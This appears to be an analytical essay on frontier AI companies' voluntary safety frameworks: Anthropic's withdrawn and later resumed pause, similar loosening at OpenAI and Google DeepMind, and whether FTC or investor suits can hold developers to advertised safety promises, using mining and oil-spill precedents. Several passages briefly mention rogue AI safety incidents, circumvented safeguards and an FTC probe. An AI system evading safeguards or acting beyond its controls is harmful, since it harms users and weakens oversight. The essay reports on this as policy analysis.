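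Anthropic thus began a pause nine months after withdrawing its general promise to pause. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. However, a company that stops releasing models can still train them and use them internally, and it can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. In his response to version 3.0, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at significant cost, but by early December the pause had lasted only days.

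### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped the pause. Under the original version, OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The new version instead requires sufficient safeguards, which leaves more to the judgment of OpenAI's staff and leaders. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and said it would handle that risk through its rules on how models behave and how people may use them.

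Like Anthropic, OpenAI added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to lower its requirements secretly, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

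OpenAI published a list of the changes, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that it didn't mention that the company had stopped requiring safety tests on fine-tuned versions of its models, which are trained further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning can bring out dangerous abilities that the ordinary version does not show. Most customers, who did not know the old document as well as Adler did, would not have noticed the omission.

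The revised framework still affected what OpenAI did. In 2026, the company paused training for two weeks and strengthened its safeguards for Astra. But the pause was short, and it came just after the break-in at Hugging Face, when many people were watching the company. The bond argument predicts that companies will behave best when keeping a promise requires little sacrifice and a breach would be conspicuous, so this episode provides little evidence about whether OpenAI would take a long pause that nobody was demanding.

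Google DeepMind added similar flexibility in February 2025. It described some safeguards in its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. By the spring of 2025, all three developers had tied at least some of their promises to competitors' behaviour.

Google DeepMind's most public dispute was over what it had to disclose. On 25 March 2025, Google publicly released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without the usual model card. It called the release experimental and published a short card about three weeks later. In August, TIME reported that 60 British MPs had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul summit pledge. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

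Google had not announced any change to its promise. It had treated a model that millions of people could use as not fully released, which it could do because the pledge did not define "release." The pledge also set no penalty, so the legislators could only complain.

### Who reacted to the change in the RSP

Anthropic's decision drew a lot of attention, and according to Mowshowitz, almost all mainstream coverage described it as a retreat from the company's core safety promises. He and other writers on AI risk were especially critical, and Anthropic has drawn many of its recruits from their readers.

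Some staff defended the decision in public. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company had misjudged how governments would behave, which he called "sad", and that the new commitments to openness still had some force. Hubinger, who had defended the old policy most firmly, agreed that people should expect less from such policies, because they had depended on governments turning them into regulation. According to Karnofsky, people inside the company also debated at length whether the new goals would motivate them as strongly as the threat of a pause. None of this amounted to a revolt, though employees who disagreed may have kept quiet or left without saying why.

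Investors did not visibly object, and Anthropic raised its $30 billion in the same month.

Legislators' reaction to the news is less clear. Karnofsky thought they might conclude that the companies' statements about safety were empty talk, or that the companies could not keep the risks low without regulation. He considered both largely true. GovAI concluded that if Anthropic cannot act safely alone, it should campaign harder for strong rules. GovAI also worried that other developers would cite the change as a reason to weaken their own promises without offering Risk Reports or anything similar in return.

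Customers' reactions are the hardest to measure. Anthropic's revenue grew steeply in 2026 and reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, but this does not show that customers were indifferent, because nobody knows what the company would have earned if it had kept its promise to pause. If it would otherwise have earned $17.7 billion that quarter, then dropping the promise cost it 5 percent of its sales, or almost $900 million, even though revenue was still growing quickly.

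Some customers may never have heard of the pause clause, and others may have disliked the change but found that no competitor promised more. Anthropic may also have regained some trust around the same time by refusing the Department of War's terms. Mowshowitz credited the company for this and wrote that he had more hope for companies that take a stand now than for those that promise to take one later.

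Anthropic's executives can't easily measure the loss either, although they have much better sales data than outsiders do. This weakens the bond, because executives who see revenue rise after they rewrite a promise may conclude that the change cost them nothing.

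## Can a company be held to a safety promise it has advertised?

Someone who relied on Anthropic's promise to pause would have little chance of winning a lawsuit against the company for dropping it. Under American law, a promise about the future is generally misleading only if the company did not mean it at the time or kept advertising it after giving it up, and Anthropic announced the change openly. A company faces much greater legal risk if it misstates a fact, such as by telling customers it ran a test that it had skipped.

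The two main legal routes are a case by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and a suit by investors who lost money.

### What the FTC must prove

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. To show deception, it must prove that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead people who interpreted it reasonably. The claim or omission must also be *material*, meaning likely to influence what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, so a developer would need supporting test results before advertising that it blocks 99 percent of requests for help with weapons.

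An unfairness claim does not depend on advertising, so a developer that never mentioned safety could still face one. The FTC would have to prove that a practice is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh the harm.

Materiality may be the hardest part of a deception case over a safety framework. The FTC usually presumes that claims about safety matter to buyers, but in most of its cases the danger was to the buyers themselves. Testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons mainly protects people other than the buyer. The developer's marketing could help the FTC, because a company that puts its framework in a sales brochure presumably expects customers to care about it.

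The closest precedent is the privacy policy. In the late 1990s most American websites had no legal duty to publish one, but many did to reassure customers, and the FTC treated breaking a published policy as deception. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons for children, of rewriting its policy and then renting out data it had collected under the old one. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

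### What investors must prove

Investors can sue for fraud over almost any public statement that affects a company's share price, including a blog post or a safety framework. They can sue over a prospectus under a separate, stricter law.

| | FTC deception case | Investor fraud suit | Suit over a prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | The FTC | People who bought or sold shares | People who bought shares issued under the prospectus |
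| To whom the false claim must matter | A reasonable consumer | A reasonable investor | A reasonable investor |
| Must the company have known it was false? | No | Yes, or have been reckless | No |
| Must anyone have lost money? | No | Yes, because of the falsehood | Yes, but the company must prove it if the loss had another cause |

US law protects many corporate forecasts from fraud suits if the company attaches meaningful warnings, but this protection does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to be more careful with its 2026 prospectus than with anything the company had published before.

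Investors can recover only if the share price falls. If a developer secretly skipped its safety tests and earned more by releasing a model two months early, its shares might well rise. Shareholders would have no loss to sue over until something went wrong. Even then, any settlement would go to shareholders, and the people the model had harmed would have to bring their own claims.

### Puffery

Courts dismiss claims based on *puffery*, which is praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it, such as "We take safety seriously". Anthropic's founders tell prospective shareholders that the company is "a deeply values-driven organization" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). An investor would struggle to prove this false, whatever the company did.

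Anthropic's more specific statements would be easier to test.

| Anthropic's statement | What a court could compare it with |
|---|---|
| It is "deeply values-driven" (2026 prospectus) | Nothing measurable |
| Its safety measures "significantly reduce the risk" of unintended behaviour (sales sheet) | Test results, though "significantly" leaves room for argument |
| It will pause training if its security is not ready (2023 RSP) | Evidence of what executives intended at the time |
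| It will test for dangerous abilities at least every three months (2023 RSP) | The dates of the tests |

The testing schedule is the most useful of these promises to the public and also the riskiest to advertise. The company has some protection against trivial complaints because a lapse must be material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable customer or investor. A court would be unlikely to find it material that Anthropic once finished its tests three days late, but it might decide otherwise if a test was never done.

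Companies can also mislead with statements that are literally true. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Anthropic defended itself by citing its tests for dangerous abilities and the RSP, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. City AM accurately described the RSP as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards, but by then the policy required a delay in only two situations, both of which depended on competitors. The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves, so a developer that promoted its policy this way without mentioning the limits would be taking some risk.

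### Massey Energy

The coal company Massey Energy gave its investors both slogans and statistics about safety. In 2006 a fire killed two miners at one of its West Virginia mines. Massey pleaded guilty to ten criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.2 million, according to *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia in a later investor suit. The company then began repairing its reputation.

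In its 2007 annual report, Massey gave its formula for success as "S-1 + P-2 + M-3 = shareholder value", which meant safety first, production second and measurement third. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, told an investor conference that "we have a better safety performance than the industry". The company also reported that injuries serious enough to keep miners from their normal work had fallen from 2.05 per 200,000 hours in 2007 to 1.67 in 2009.

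On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 men. Investors sued within a month and later compared the company's claims with inspectors' records and miners' testimony.

| What Massey told investors | What the investors alleged |
|---|---|
| It was safer than the rest of the industry | It had the worst fatality rate in the nation |
| Its safety programs "far exceed the law" | Inspectors shut down parts of Upper Big Branch 54 times in 2009 |
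| Safety came before production | Managers made miners load coal before ventilation was in place |
| Its injury rate was falling | Inspectors used their stronger enforcement powers at its large underground mines more than twice as often as the national average in 2009 |

Judge Irene Berger refused to dismiss the suit in March 2012, according to *Judge Won't Dismiss Massey Shareholder Suit Over Safety* (Insurance Journal, 2012). She had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so she did not find that Massey had lied. But she denied the company's motions in full, which let the investors pursue claims based on its slogans as well as its statistics. "Safety first" would often be puffery on its own, but it is harder to dismiss as empty talk when a company insists that it is "not just a slogan", links it to profits and publishes figures to support it.

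Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey in 2011, settled the case before trial for $265 million, and the court approved the settlement in 2014. Robbins Geller, a law firm for the investors, put their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars. Prosecutors had less success with similar accusations against Blankenship. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules, for which he served a year in prison, but acquitted him of lying to investors and regulators. Prosecutors had to prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than investors face in a civil suit.

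The investors could write such a detailed complaint because federal inspectors had spent years recording violations and miners had testified to Congress. No agency keeps comparable records of AI developers' missed tests or weak safeguards, so investors suing a developer would probably have to rely on whistleblowers and the company's own disclosures, at least until a judge let them demand internal documents.

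### BP and Peabody

Fifteen days after the Upper Big Branch disaster, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. BP, which was drilling the well, had assured investors for years that it had improved its safety after earlier accidents.

In 2012 Judge Keith Ellison dismissed much of the investors' case, including many claims based on BP's general assurances about safety, but let them pursue some more specific claims. The investors alleged that BP had overstated how widely its new safety management system applied, because the system did not cover rigs owned by contractors, such as Transocean's Deepwater Horizon. An AI developer could face a similar allegation if it advertised a safety framework without mentioning that the framework exempts some models.

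Investors who had bought shares before the explosion then failed to win permission to sue as a group. They argued that they would not have bought if they had known the real danger, but the courts held that they could not assume this of every investor, since some might have accepted the risk. Investors who bought after the explosion had a simpler complaint. BP had said that about 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking, while its own data suggested that the flow might be as high as 146,000. BP paid $525 million in 2012 to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission over its estimates, and $175 million in 2016 to settle with these investors.

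A more recent case against the coal company Peabody Energy followed a similar pattern. In 2022 Judge Kevin Castel allowed investors to pursue claims that Peabody had misled them about a fire at one of its mines. According to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2022), he dismissed the rest because the company's statements before the fire were too vague or enthusiastic for a reasonable investor to rely on, and its later estimates of when mining would resume were forecasts or opinions based on incomplete information.

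Judging from the BP and Peabody cases, a developer whose model caused a disaster would face the most legal risk for what it said after the trouble started, such as how many systems the model had broken into. Years of general assurances beforehand would be much harder to use against it. Massey is the exception, but it had published figures and comparisons that investors could dispute.

### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

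On 30 September 2026 an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks from their products, as Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. The inquiry had begun that summer. The news came four days after Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents.

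Two weeks later the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas used to gather evidence before possible litigation. A spokesperson told CBS News that the demands concerned potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC did not publish the demands, but according to an anonymous source in Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, each was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. With the marketing materials, the agency could compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

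OpenAI replied that safety remained a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no statement from Anthropic in the early reports. But Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the investigation could bring significant costs and force the company to change how it designs its models.

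On 26 October, the day the prospectus became public, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency said people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them. By early December it had announced no complaint, settlement or finding against any of the companies. The FTC can close an inquiry without taking action, and a demand for documents is not evidence that a company broke the law.

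Anthropic had warned investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Curi thought the agency's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm this warning. But OpenAI also received a subpoena, and both companies' models had been involved in incidents that would interest any consumer protection agency.

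On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, eight states went further and sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The complaint concerns harm to users, but the case may still show how specific a claim about an AI system's safety must be before a court treats it as more than puffery.

### Honest or merely careful?

Legal risk seems to have made Anthropic more honest about what has already gone wrong. Its prospectus says its safeguards "have been" circumvented, whereas its sales sheet gives customers little idea of this. Companies have learned to write this way from investors' lawsuits. In 2018 Google discovered that a software flaw had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in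 2021 that investors could sue, because presenting a risk as hypothetical can be misleading if it has already come true. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The prospectus is also franker, and less reassuring, than the first RSP about what might happen next. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as Ortutay reports. In the first RSP, Anthropic said it would stop if this happened. In the prospectus, it instead listed the likely damage to its business, such as safety incidents and new regulation. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to Nolan.

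But legal risk can also lead companies to warn about so many dangers that readers can't tell which are likely. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic's more dangerous product and its dispute with the government explain some of the difference. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum wrote 50,400 words without warning of human extinction.

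The frameworks also contain plenty of cautious wording. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and says its public safety goals are not hard commitments. On its website, Anthropic (2026) says it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, which would be true even if it had met only a few. Such phrases make it harder to argue that a reasonable reader took the policy as a guarantee. They protect a company less if its executives or salespeople then describe the policy as binding, because the FTC does not let a company correct a misleading headline with a disclaimer that few people will read.

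It is much less clear that fear of lawsuits caused Anthropic to loosen the RSP. The timing fits, since the company dropped its pause commitment almost two months after SB 53's truthfulness rule took effect and eight months before it filed its prospectus. But liability was not among the reasons Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky gave for the change, which included competition and the lack of regulation. The new version also requires regular Risk Reports, which give potential plaintiffs more material to use against the company. A company mainly worried about lawsuits would probably not have added them.

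Lawyers' fears made several Canadian chemical companies hesitate over the first Responsible Care statement. Privacy policies are also a warning that enforcement can lead companies to promise less. Once the FTC began enforcing these policies, a company could reduce its risk by reserving the right to do almost anything with customers' data, and many companies now have long policies that few customers read.

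Investors generally can't sue a company over pure silence unless some other rule required it to speak, so a developer that never advertises its testing faces less risk of investor lawsuits than one that describes its tests in detail and gets something wrong. The FTC's request for marketing materials could strengthen the incentive to stay silent if executives conclude that promoting safety leads to subpoenas. SB 53 partly removes the option of silence, but a developer can still write its framework so loosely that it would be difficult to break.
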